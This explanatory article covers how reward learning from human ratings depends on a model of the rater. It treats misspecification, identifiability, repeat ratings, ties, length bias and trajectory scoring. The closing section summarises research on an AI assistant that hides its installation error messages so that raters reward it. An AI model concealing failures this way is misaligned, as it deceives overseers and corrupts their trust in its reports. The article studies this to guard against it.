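# Validating models of human raters before trusting rewards learned from them

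## Why a reward learned from ratings depends on a model of the rater

Developers often want behaviour from an AI system that they can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. The standard way to train for such behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters look at pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm uses their picks to infer a reward function, which gives each output or behaviour a number. Further training then pushes the system towards outputs with high numbers.

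Inferring rewards from raters' picks requires an assumption about how people choose. A rater makes each pick in a few seconds on a screen, but the reward function should express what the rater values. A rater model connects the two with a formula for the probability of each possible answer, given a reward function and any other parameters. Every method that learns a reward from ratings contains such a formula, whether or not anyone has checked it. If the formula is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong too, and can stay wrong no matter how many ratings are collected.

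### From picks to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, contractors chose the better clip, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. One neural network learned rewards that would explain these choices, while another learned to act to collect those rewards. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

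Language-model developers use the same method, but with two responses to a prompt instead of two clips. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response and fits the same rater model, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that adjusts the language model without building a separate reward function, still assumes the same link between choices and reward differences, as Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*.

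For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the model is:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

When the rationality parameter β is 1 and A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or a 73% chance that the rater chooses A. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random whatever the rewards, and at β = 5 a gap of 1 is enough for the rater to choose the better output more than 99% of the time. Researchers who simulate raters have to choose a value for β. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), which calls β the "rationality coefficient", sets it so that about 95% of simulated answers agree with the reward.

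The Bradley-Terry formula is easier to handle in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 73% chance has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or log-odds of about 1. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a 27% chance has log-odds of about −1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal β times the reward gap.

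Fitting applies the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. In practice the algorithm minimises log loss, the average negative log probability the model gave to the observed answers. If a model gives A a probability of 73%, each rater who chooses A adds 0.31 to the total before averaging, and each rater who chooses B adds 1.31. A model that always gives 50% to each answer scores 0.69 whatever the raters choose.

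Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 73 choose A. A reward gap of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 1 gives 0.58. A gap of 3 gives 0.86, because it assigns too low a probability to the 27 choices of B. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(73/27), or about 0.99, which is the gap the algorithm learns. The loss is still above zero there, because raters who choose A only 73% of the time are partly unpredictable even to someone who knows their rewards exactly. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that is fitted to many pairs at once and also assigns rewards to outputs nobody has compared.

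Comparisons do not determine the rewards uniquely. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every difference, and so every prediction, unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that comparisons can identify only what affects reward differences. Doubling all rewards and halving β also leaves the predictions unchanged, so most work sets β to 1. Neither change affects which output ranks higher, but the second is harmless only if the same β holds for every rater and every pair.

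### The same answers, different rewards

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) observe in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the loss is undefined until someone chooses a formula for the choice probabilities. Bradley-Terry is one of several such formulas. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", in *Lecture 2* of the same course.

Even a small change to the formula changes the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues modified the plain formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people keep making slips however obvious the better clip is. If 94 of 100 raters choose A, the plain formula gives a reward gap of ln(94/6), or 2.8. The modified formula assumes that 10 of the raters answered at random and 5 of those chose A. That leaves 89 of the other 90 raters choosing A, which gives a gap of ln(89),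 or 4.5. Both formulas reproduce the 94% exactly, so this pair of clips gives no reason to prefer either.

At least those two agree that A is better. An even split can hide more. Imagine two summaries of a long report, where A keeps an awkward caveat and B drops it and is shorter. Two hundred raters see the pair, and 100 choose each. At least three stories fit:

| What is going on | Reward gap, A minus B | β | Predicted share choosing A |
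|---|---|---|---|
| The caveat does not matter | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| The caveat matters a lot, but raters miss it | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Half the raters want completeness, half want brevity | 2 for one half, −2 for the other | 1 | 50% (88% in one half, 12% in the other) |

A Bradley-Terry fit with one reward and one β returns a gap of zero in all three cases. If the caveat really does not matter, the gap is correct and the system may write either summary. If raters missed the caveat, the system learns that it can drop important caveats without penalty. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close", and argues that this is where subtle misalignment occurs, because a response can be both fluent and misleading, and a hurried rater notices the fluency. If the raters form two camps, the gap of zero matches no rater's preference. The developer could average the camps,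 side with one of them or build two systems, but the fit averages them without showing that there was a choice. The pooled data also do not reveal the camps, since paired choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

### Two ways the inference fails

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two problems that are easily confused. They study rewards inferred from demonstrations of a task, but the distinction also applies to ratings.

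A model of the rater is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches how raters really answer. The fit still converges and returns a number for every output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that these numbers are those of the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest, in log loss, to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

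The Bradley-Terry model that best fits the ratings can still rank outputs in the wrong order. Xing constructs a case with three outputs whose true rewards are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and with raters whose attention varies from pair to pair. In one version, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, where the difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better output in every pair. But in a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds have to add up. If A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2.0, then A must beat C by 2.4, which means 92% of raters would prefer A to C, not 60%. The model therefore can't match all three percentages, and B's large margin over C raises B's fitted reward. With C set to zero and the three pairs equally common, B gets a reward of about 1.1 and A about 1.0, so the best output ranks second. Collecting more ratings would make the three percentages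 more precise but wouldn't correct the order.

Real votes show the same kind of misfit, though it is mild. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and measured how far the log-odds fail to add up around loops of models. This failure accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). Inattention could be the cause, but so could pooling different prompts and voters. After allowing for noise, the best single reward loses about 0.0013 bits per vote in prediction, on a scale where a 50/50 guess loses one bit. That hardly matters for ranking chatbots, but it is less reassuring for training, because the average over all votes can look excellent even when the reward does badly on the few comparisons with a hidden flaw.

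Lack of identifiability is a separate problem. A model is identifiable if unlimited data from it would determine the parameters of interest, up to differences that do not matter. Here, the reward may remain undetermined even if the model is correct and the data unlimited. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing A over B as a default tendency plus β times the reward gap, and lets all three vary from pair to pair. Suppose 73% of raters choose A, so the log-odds are about 1. The reward gap could be 1, with β = 1 and no default tendency. It could also be 10, with β = 0.1 because raters barely notice it. Or B could be better by 1, with β = 1 and a habit of picking the longer response adding 2 in favour of A. More ratings would make the estimate of the log-odds more precise but would not show which of these explanations is correct.

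Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for behaviour in general: any reward function fits any behaviour under some account of how the person plans. They argue that preferring simpler accounts does not help, because a person who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for achieving it, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Ruling out the second description requires something beyond the observed choices, such as an assumption about which mistakes people make.

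Misspecification and lack of identifiability need different repairs. A misspecified model needs a better formula, and the data often help in finding one, because they tend to contain patterns the wrong model cannot reproduce, such as the log-odds that did not add up. Lack of identifiability produces no such patterns, because the rival explanations all fit the data equally well. Resolving it takes a new kind of data, such as response times, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

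A model of the rater can fit the choices perfectly and still return the wrong reward. Suppose raters add a bonus for length to each output's real value. The log-odds of their choices still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices perfectly, but the reward it returns is value plus the length bonus. A developer who checked only the fit would then train a system to be long-winded.

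*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) seems about right in concluding that RLHF can still produce useful systems, but that the reward behind them is only partly identified, depends on how the raters are pooled, and holds only for the range of outputs that raters compared. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of misspecification. They ask whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

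### Tests from cognitive modelling

Cognitive scientists face the same problem when they infer what someone has learned or wants from a series of choices. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the field's routine for handling it to beginners. Applied to raters, the routine starts with two checks before anyone trusts the fitted values: whether unlimited data could reveal the reward at all, and whether the analysis works on simulated raters, whose rewards the analyst chose and therefore knows. The analyst then compares rater models by how well they predict choices kept out of the fitting. The best model may still fit poorly, because the comparison ranks only the models someone included, so the analyst also checks whether answers simulated from it look like the real ones. The next check is whether raters differ in ways that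 a single set of parameters hides. The last question is whether the reward is good enough to use, and Wilson and Collins say that no rule of thumb settles when a model is good enough. A psychologist can report the model's limits without settling this, but a developer about to train a system to maximize the reward has to decide.

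## Collecting ratings that can test a rater model

A typical preference dataset records only the prompt, the two responses and the winner for each comparison. That is enough to fit a Bradley-Terry model but provides little for testing one. In the earlier example, a developer couldn't tell from this data whether raters split evenly over the two summaries because they were guessing or because two groups held firm, opposing preferences. To tell, the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person and how that person answers when asked the same question again.

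Few existing datasets offer this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that datasets often include time stamps but don't reliably include rater identifiers. In the widely used datasets, the same person also rarely rates the same output twice, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. A developer who wants to test a rater model therefore has to plan for the test before collecting any ratings.

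### What to record

| Feature of the dataset | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each rater | Which answers come from one person; every check below that compares a rater with themselves needs it |
| Several raters on the same item | How often different people disagree |
| Repeated items | Answers that change although the question has not |
| Swapped presentation order | A habit of choosing the left or right response |
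| Reworded items | Answers that follow the wording instead of the content |
| "About the same" and "cannot tell" options | Choices that raters make only because the form demands one |
| Time stamps | Drift during a session, hurried answers, repeats that come too soon |

Order effects can be large. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

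Many studies randomise the order of the two responses, including *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers. Randomising keeps raters' habit of favouring one side from helping either response, and a developer who also stores the order can measure that habit. If 80% of raters choose A when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and β is 1, the reward gap is the midpoint, 0.90, and being on the left adds 0.49. Someone who pooled the two orders would see 70% and infer a gap of 0.85. The error is small here but grows as the habit gets stronger.

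Rewording a question takes more care because the new wording must keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair. They reject pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because completeness is a new criterion, so a rater may reasonably answer differently. Time stamps require no extra questions, and they also provide response times, which can carry information about the reward.

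### What repeats and ties add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a developer gains from repeating questions and offering a tie option. They assume that each rater has stable dispositions, meaning that on a given question the rater has fixed probabilities of preferring A, preferring B, and having no strict preference. The last category covers ties, refusals and pairs the rater cannot compare. The rater's lean is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, a number between −1 and 1.

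Three quantities then describe the question. The average preference μ is the mean lean across raters. The persistent disagreement τ is the variance of that lean. τ is 0 if all raters lean the same way to the same degree, and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B. The non-binary mass α is the average probability that a rater has no strict preference.

If everyone must choose and raters with no preference toss a fair coin, the share choosing A is (1 + μ) / 2, so a 70% share means μ = 0.4. The other two quantities remain almost unconstrained. α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.84, as long as their sum is at most 0.84. More raters would not narrow these ranges. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably separate two situations with the same μ. The fair coin is also a generous assumption, because if undecided raters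 favour one side, the estimate of μ is biased too.

Asking the same rater twice identifies τ. A rater with lean m chooses A with probability (1 + m) / 2, and so gives two different answers with probability (1 − m²) / 2. For two different raters the probability is (1 − μ²) / 2. Averaging the first expression over raters and subtracting it from the second leaves half the variance of m:

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves)

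If 70% of raters prefer A, two different raters disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Suppose raters who are asked the same question twice change their answer 30% of the time. Then τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24. If they changed their answer 42% of the time, τ would be zero, and if they never changed it, τ would be 0.84.

Comparing how often raters disagree with themselves and with each other already tests a rater model. A Bradley-Terry model with one reward and one β gives every rater the same choice probability on a given question, so raters who answer it twice should disagree with themselves as often as they disagree with each other. If they disagree with themselves less, the raters differ in some lasting way, and no choice of shared rewards will fix the model.

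In the two-summary example, one camp preferred the caveat with probability 88% and the other with probability 12%. A member of either camp who judged the pair twice would contradict themselves 21% of the time, while two raters picked at random would disagree 50% of the time, which gives τ = 0.58. Repeats would therefore reveal the camps, but they wouldn't distinguish a caveat that doesn't matter from one that everybody misses, because in both cases raters choose at random and τ is zero.

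τ also doesn't determine how the raters are divided. The figures 70%, 42% and 30% fit a population in which half the raters choose A about 94% of the time and the other half about 46%. They fit equally well if 40% of raters always choose A and 60% choose at random, with equal odds. A tie option can distinguish these cases. If the raters who choose at random have no preference, the answers become 40% for A, 60% ties and none for B, so α is 0.6 and a developer can favour A without going against anybody's preference. If everyone has a strict preference each time, the split stays at 70 to 30 and α is 0. A tie option without repeats would give μ and α but not τ, so the dataset needs both a tie option and repeats.

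Separate buttons for "about the same" and "cannot tell" are useful because a rater who finds two answers equally good gives information about the reward, unlike one who cannot follow either answer. Saravanan and colleagues combine the two cases in α. Ties are common enough to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks were ties. Developers who reduce every comparison to a chosen and a rejected response discard ties, but they should at least keep them for testing.

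Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated questions that each called for one of three remedies: averaging out noise, personalising the system, or asking again. A rule that used only forced choices picked the right remedy at close to chance. Using repeats alone or ties alone partly distinguished the three cases, and only using both distinguished them fully. The simulated raters followed the theory's assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real raters behave this way.

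### How many repeats

Estimates of τ for a single question are rough. With 100 repeated answers and 30% self-disagreement, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39% because of sampling error alone. Even if the 42% were known exactly, τ could be anything from 0.06 to 0.42. Most projects will do better to spread repeats over many questions and estimate an average τ. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of items as a light check, which means 500 extra ratings in a project of 10,000. That many repeats would give the average τ to within about 0.08, if disagreement between raters is well measured.

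Disagreement between raters can be measured by counting how often pairs of different raters disagree on the same question. The pairs must share a question, because pooling answers across questions first would make differences between questions look like disagreement between people. A shortcut is to compute 2 × share × (1 − share) from the share of raters choosing A on each question, but when few raters see each question, this understates disagreement and so understates τ, by (1 − μ²) / n for n raters. With five raters and μ = 0.4, the shortfall is 0.17, which is most of the 0.24 in the example.

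### When the second answer is not a fresh one

The formula for τ assumes that, once a rater's dispositions are fixed, the second answer is a new draw from the same probabilities, independent of the first. This assumption fails if raters remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose all raters are alike and each chooses A 70% of the time, so that true self-disagreement is 42% and τ is zero. If raters copy their earlier answer from memory on two repeats out of seven, self-disagreement falls to 30% and the formula gives 0.24. A developer would then wrongly conclude that the raters have lasting differences.

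How much raters remember is uncertain. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice, but on 200 occasions the page showed them the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time. This suggests that people poorly remember choices they made moments earlier, though the page didn't show the two responses side by side, which might have reminded them. Some justifications still described the response the person had originally picked, so people can retain a choice without being able to report it. The experiment is also a reason not to treat a written justification as proof that a rating was sincere.

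Spacing out repeated items makes raters less likely to remember their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues advise placing at least 20 other items between repeats, and waiting one to two weeks for datasets that many people will use. A developer can also vary the delay to check for memory effects. If self-agreement is high after ten minutes and much lower after a week, some of the early agreement was probably memory. But during a long delay, people may also change their minds or read new instructions, which raises self-disagreement and makes τ look too small.

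A position habit is another source of false agreement. Raters with no preferences might always click the left-hand response. If the order varies between raters but each rater sees the same order both times, different raters will disagree half the time but never contradict themselves, so the formula will return its maximum, τ = 1. Swapping the order on every repeat would make the same raters contradict themselves each time, giving an impossible τ of −1. It is safer to show half the repeats in the original order and half swapped, because a difference between the two rates of self-disagreement reveals the habit.

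### How steady raters turn out to be

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, and the overall figure is uncertain by more than ten points either way.

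The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will often contradict themselves, so a self-agreement rate like 68% doesn't by itself count against the model. A rater who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². At a reward gap of 1, where p is 73%, that comes to 61%. Raters who choose their favoured response 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time. The model fits poorly when raters agree with themselves more often than they agree with each other.

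The researchers responded by dropping the slight preferences, which left 291 pairs with clear ones. This is a mistake when testing a rater model, because removing the close calls makes raters look more decisive than they are and raises the estimated β. It may be reasonable when the aim is a clean training signal.

Other judgements are steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people score the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. All the repeat scores fell within one point of the originals, compared with about half if people had scored at random. Yet different raters agreed only modestly about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We would expect this pattern of individual consistency and disagreement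 between raters when τ is large, although these people were judging similarity, not which response they preferred.

Repeat ratings are needed even when averages are stable. *LLMAdBench* split its human answers into random halves many times and re-estimated the preferences in each half, with a reliability of about 0.97. Averages over many raters can be that stable even if individual raters answer at random or belong to groups with opposite preferences, because both halves will contain a similar mix of raters.

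A reward model's accuracy is also a poor indicator of unstable ratings. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved a small model's average reward margin between chosen and rejected responses, and reversing about 33% halved a larger model's. Reversing labels on the closest pairs, where raters waver most, did far more harm than reversing the same number on clear pairs.

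### Four reasons for an inconsistent rating

Knowing that a rater gave two different answers isn't enough to decide how to handle them. Ghafouri and colleagues use sixty years of survey research to sort ratings into four kinds, with examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference to report. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a plain "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Constructed preferences are judgements that people assemble from whatever considerations come to mind when asked. One rater gave both 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and could have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Measurement artifacts come from problems with the task, as when a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that repeated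 the prompt. Genuine preferences reflect the rater's values or tastes, but they can also vary if the rater is undecided.

The distinction matters for training. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that if somebody chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object to doing the same with non-attitudes, or with answers that change with wording and order. For paired comparisons, the objection seems strongest when raters without a view fall back on a habit, such as the preference for longer responses described earlier. A rater without a view who chooses at random pulls the fitted reward gap towards zero, which is correct for two equally good greetings.

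To see how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Fifteen points is roughly one standard deviation of a rater's ordinary shifts. They found gaps this large in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is.

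Both percentages are imperfect measures of how often raters contradict themselves. The PRISM pairs were matched by prompt, but only 65 of the 136 also had identical responses, and people can reasonably give different scores to different responses. The same paper also reports a rate of 55% over a wider set of 43,933 similar pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, scored by 100 raters. In four of those pairs, one prompt asks for something worse than the other, so a 15-point gap between their scores may be correct. On the three pairs that a researcher judged equivalent, 29% of raters scored the two prompts more than 15 points apart, and 17% scored them more than 30 apart.

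Those three pairs are not equally good evidence of unstable judgement. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65, which suggests that many raters saw a difference that the researcher did not. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software are better evidence, because they averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, some up and some down.

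In a stricter analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The coding rules partly determined this result, since coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The cases show that all four kinds exist, but they can't be used to estimate how often each occurs because the sample excluded cases where people were consistent.

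### What happens when inconsistent raters go

Dropping unreliable raters can change which prompts are labeled harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half.

This is a weaker case for filtering than it seems, because the measure of inconsistency was not based on repeated questions. It compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied over the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that rater had scored. A rater who regards every question about privacy as harmful therefore counts as consistent, while one who thinks half of them are innocent counts as inconsistent, even if they would give identical scores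 a month later. The filter may remove lenient raters and those who draw finer distinctions along with careless ones, which would also help to explain why the remaining raters are stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and that raters did not fall into a reliable group and an unreliable one, so a developer cannot screen out the problem at recruitment. Repeats are a fairer basis for removing or down-weighting a rater, because they don't penalise people for drawing distinctions, but a handful per person is too few to judge anyone. Estimating each rater's reliability separately, with some use of the other raters' data to steady each estimate, handles the small number of repeats better than a cut-off.

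Consistency checks also can't detect when raters interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their interpretation consistently and pass every repeat, swap and rewording. Their disagreement goes into τ, where it looks just like a difference in values. This matters because differences in interpretation call for better instructions rather than the separate systems that people with different values may need.

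Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they reach their judgements, and checking whether items work differently for different groups. Replacing "helpful" with narrower questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity also helps. If raters agree on each of those but disagree about which response is better overall, different priorities become the more likely explanation.

### Drift during a session

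The theory behind τ treats a rater's dispositions as fixed, but they could shift over a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress or distressing material changes what raters reward, perhaps leading them to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they present no direct evidence that such strain has altered preference ratings.

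Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements in an altered state that raises the probability of choosing A by 15 percentage points. A's overall share of choices then rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, this adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. Adding more raters would not remove this bias, because the errors all favour A. Further training against the reward could magnify it.

The proposed audit uses time stamps and rater identifiers to look for changes within a session, and checks whether they follow a run of prompts about abuse, self-harm or similar subjects. The hypothesis becomes less likely if choices stay stable over time after the analyst accounts for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Randomly assigning items to early and late positions would make the comparison cleaner, since otherwise a change in the questions could be mistaken for a change in the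 rater. It would also help to repeat some items within a session and others on different days. A mood that lasts all afternoon makes two answers from that afternoon agree, which raises τ, while a mood present on only one of two days makes the answers differ, which lowers it.

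## Choosing the rater models to compare

Because a comparison ranks only the rater models that someone entered, a weak set of candidates can make a poor model look good.

Suppose that every pair contains a long answer and a short one, and that raters ignore the content and choose the long one 68% of the time. A developer compares the Bradley-Terry model with a random responder. The Bradley-Terry fit gives long answers a reward 0.75 higher than short ones and reaches a log loss of 0.63, against 0.69 for the random responder. The developer could mistake this for evidence that the raters have values worth learning, unless the comparison also includes the rule "choose the longer answer 68% of the time", which has the same log loss of 0.63.

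### Rivals that could win

Real raters tend to prefer longer text. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a site where people submit a data-analysis task and vote between two AI-written reports. The report with more words won 68.3% of 2,038 votes. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) examines three public preference datasets in which the difference in length alone predicts the preferred answer with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,819 participants in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tended to choose the longer of two explanations.

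A comparison should include a random responder, which chooses each answer with probability 50%, and a rule for each habit that raters might fall into on the task. A position rule chooses the first or left-hand answer with a fixed probability, say 55%. A length rule sets the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B to a constant times the difference in their lengths. None of these models contains a reward, so if a rater model can't predict choices better than they do, its fit gives no reason to trust the reward it returns.

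Every serious candidate should get the same terms for rater habits and the same effort in fitting. If a new model includes a position term and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't, the new one may win only because raters favour the option on the left, regardless of its theory of value. Changing one part of a model at a time also helps. *Skewed Score* (2025), which studies AI graders instead of people, does this for length by comparing the same model with and without a length term.

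*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reward-learning algorithms, provides several candidates: raters who never err, answer at random, weigh the end of a clip most heavily, or sometimes give the opposite of the answer they meant. Two models that describe different mistakes can still make the same predictions. Suppose a rater who made no mistakes would choose A with probability p. A rater who flips a fraction ε of answers chooses A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and one who guesses on a fraction λ of questions chooses A with probability λ/2 + (1 − λ)p. These formulas are identical when λ = 2ε, so no data could distinguish raters who flip 5% of their answers from raters who guess on 10% of questions.

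### The parts of a rater model

Most of the candidates in this section fit one template:

P(rater chooses A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × logistic(h + β × (S(A) − S(B)))

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which converts log-odds to a probability. S is the rater's score for an output, β is the rationality parameter, h is the rater's habit of favouring one answer regardless of the scores, and λ is the lapse rate, the share of questions on which the rater guesses. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets h and λ to zero, uses one β throughout and treats the score as the reward.

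A developer can therefore question four things separately: what the rater values and what the rater sees or believes (both of which affect S), how value becomes choice (which depends on β and λ), and the rater's nuisance habits (which enter through h).

### What the rater values

For a single answer, S can simply be its reward. A stretch of behaviour, such as a clip of a robot or part of an AI agent's work, has many steps, and the model needs a rule for combining their rewards. The usual rule is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the stretch:

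S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Knox and colleagues illustrate what the partial return model leaves out with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. They compare a path of two optimal steps with a path of two bad ones. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will choose each equally often, though most people would surely prefer the path that makes progress toward the goal.

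Their alternative is regret, the amount of reward that a stretch of behaviour gives up compared with acting optimally. If actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

S = −regret

V\* is the total reward that an ideal agent could still collect from a given point. Suppose both paths start five steps from the goal, so V\*(start) is −5. The path that moves two steps towards the goal ends three steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The path that moves two steps away ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of raters choose the better path.

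The two rules can also favour opposite clips. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clip, so partial return favours the clip of the car that is about to crash.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful when the AI system knows the task better than they do. Where luck matters, the full version also assumes that raters judge the decision and ignore the outcome, so that buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) supports this with evidence that raters trained to judge by partial return or by regret gave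 answers that fitted the matching model better than an untrained group's answers did. A developer who rewrites the instructions should therefore reconsider which rater models to compare.

The choice between partial return and regret hardly matters when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt, because the two rules make the same predictions when both stretches begin at the same point, run to the end and involve no chance. Their predictions differ when raters judge excerpts.

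### What the rater sees or believes

Regret depends on the true prospects from each point, but a rater has only an opinion about them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, put that opinion into the score, which they call the bootstrapped return:

S = partial return + V(end)

V is the reward that the rater expects to follow, rightly or wrongly. In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Path A goes one step left, to the edge of a grid, and path B takes two steps the other way. Suppose B leaves the robot three steps from the treasure, so its score is −2 − 3 = −5. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end expects six more steps after A, so A's score is −1 − 6 = −7. With β = 1, this rater prefers B 88% of the time. A rater with the same goal who believes that the grid wraps around, with the treasure one step beyond the edge, gives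 A a score of −1 − 1 = −2 and prefers A 95% of the time.

If the grid doesn't wrap around, an analyst who fits the regret model to the second rater's choices will infer a large reward at the left edge. Under certain identifiability conditions, the bootstrapped model can attribute the choice to V instead and leave the reward unchanged. The bootstrapped model reduces to the partial return model when V is zero everywhere, so comparing these two models tests whether raters consider what happens after the clip ends.

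Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater sees only part of the agent's behaviour and averages over the possibilities:

S = sum over possible histories of P(history, given what the rater saw) × return of that history

They describe an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −3, a hidden failure −4 and an untouched system 0. A rater who sees a log with no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The expected return is therefore −0.8, which is 2.2 more than a visible failure. With that difference as the log-odds, the rater prefers the log with no error message 90% of the time. A rater who knew that the log hid a failure would prefer the visible failure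 73% of the time. A plain Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first rater's choices would reward the assistant for hiding errors.

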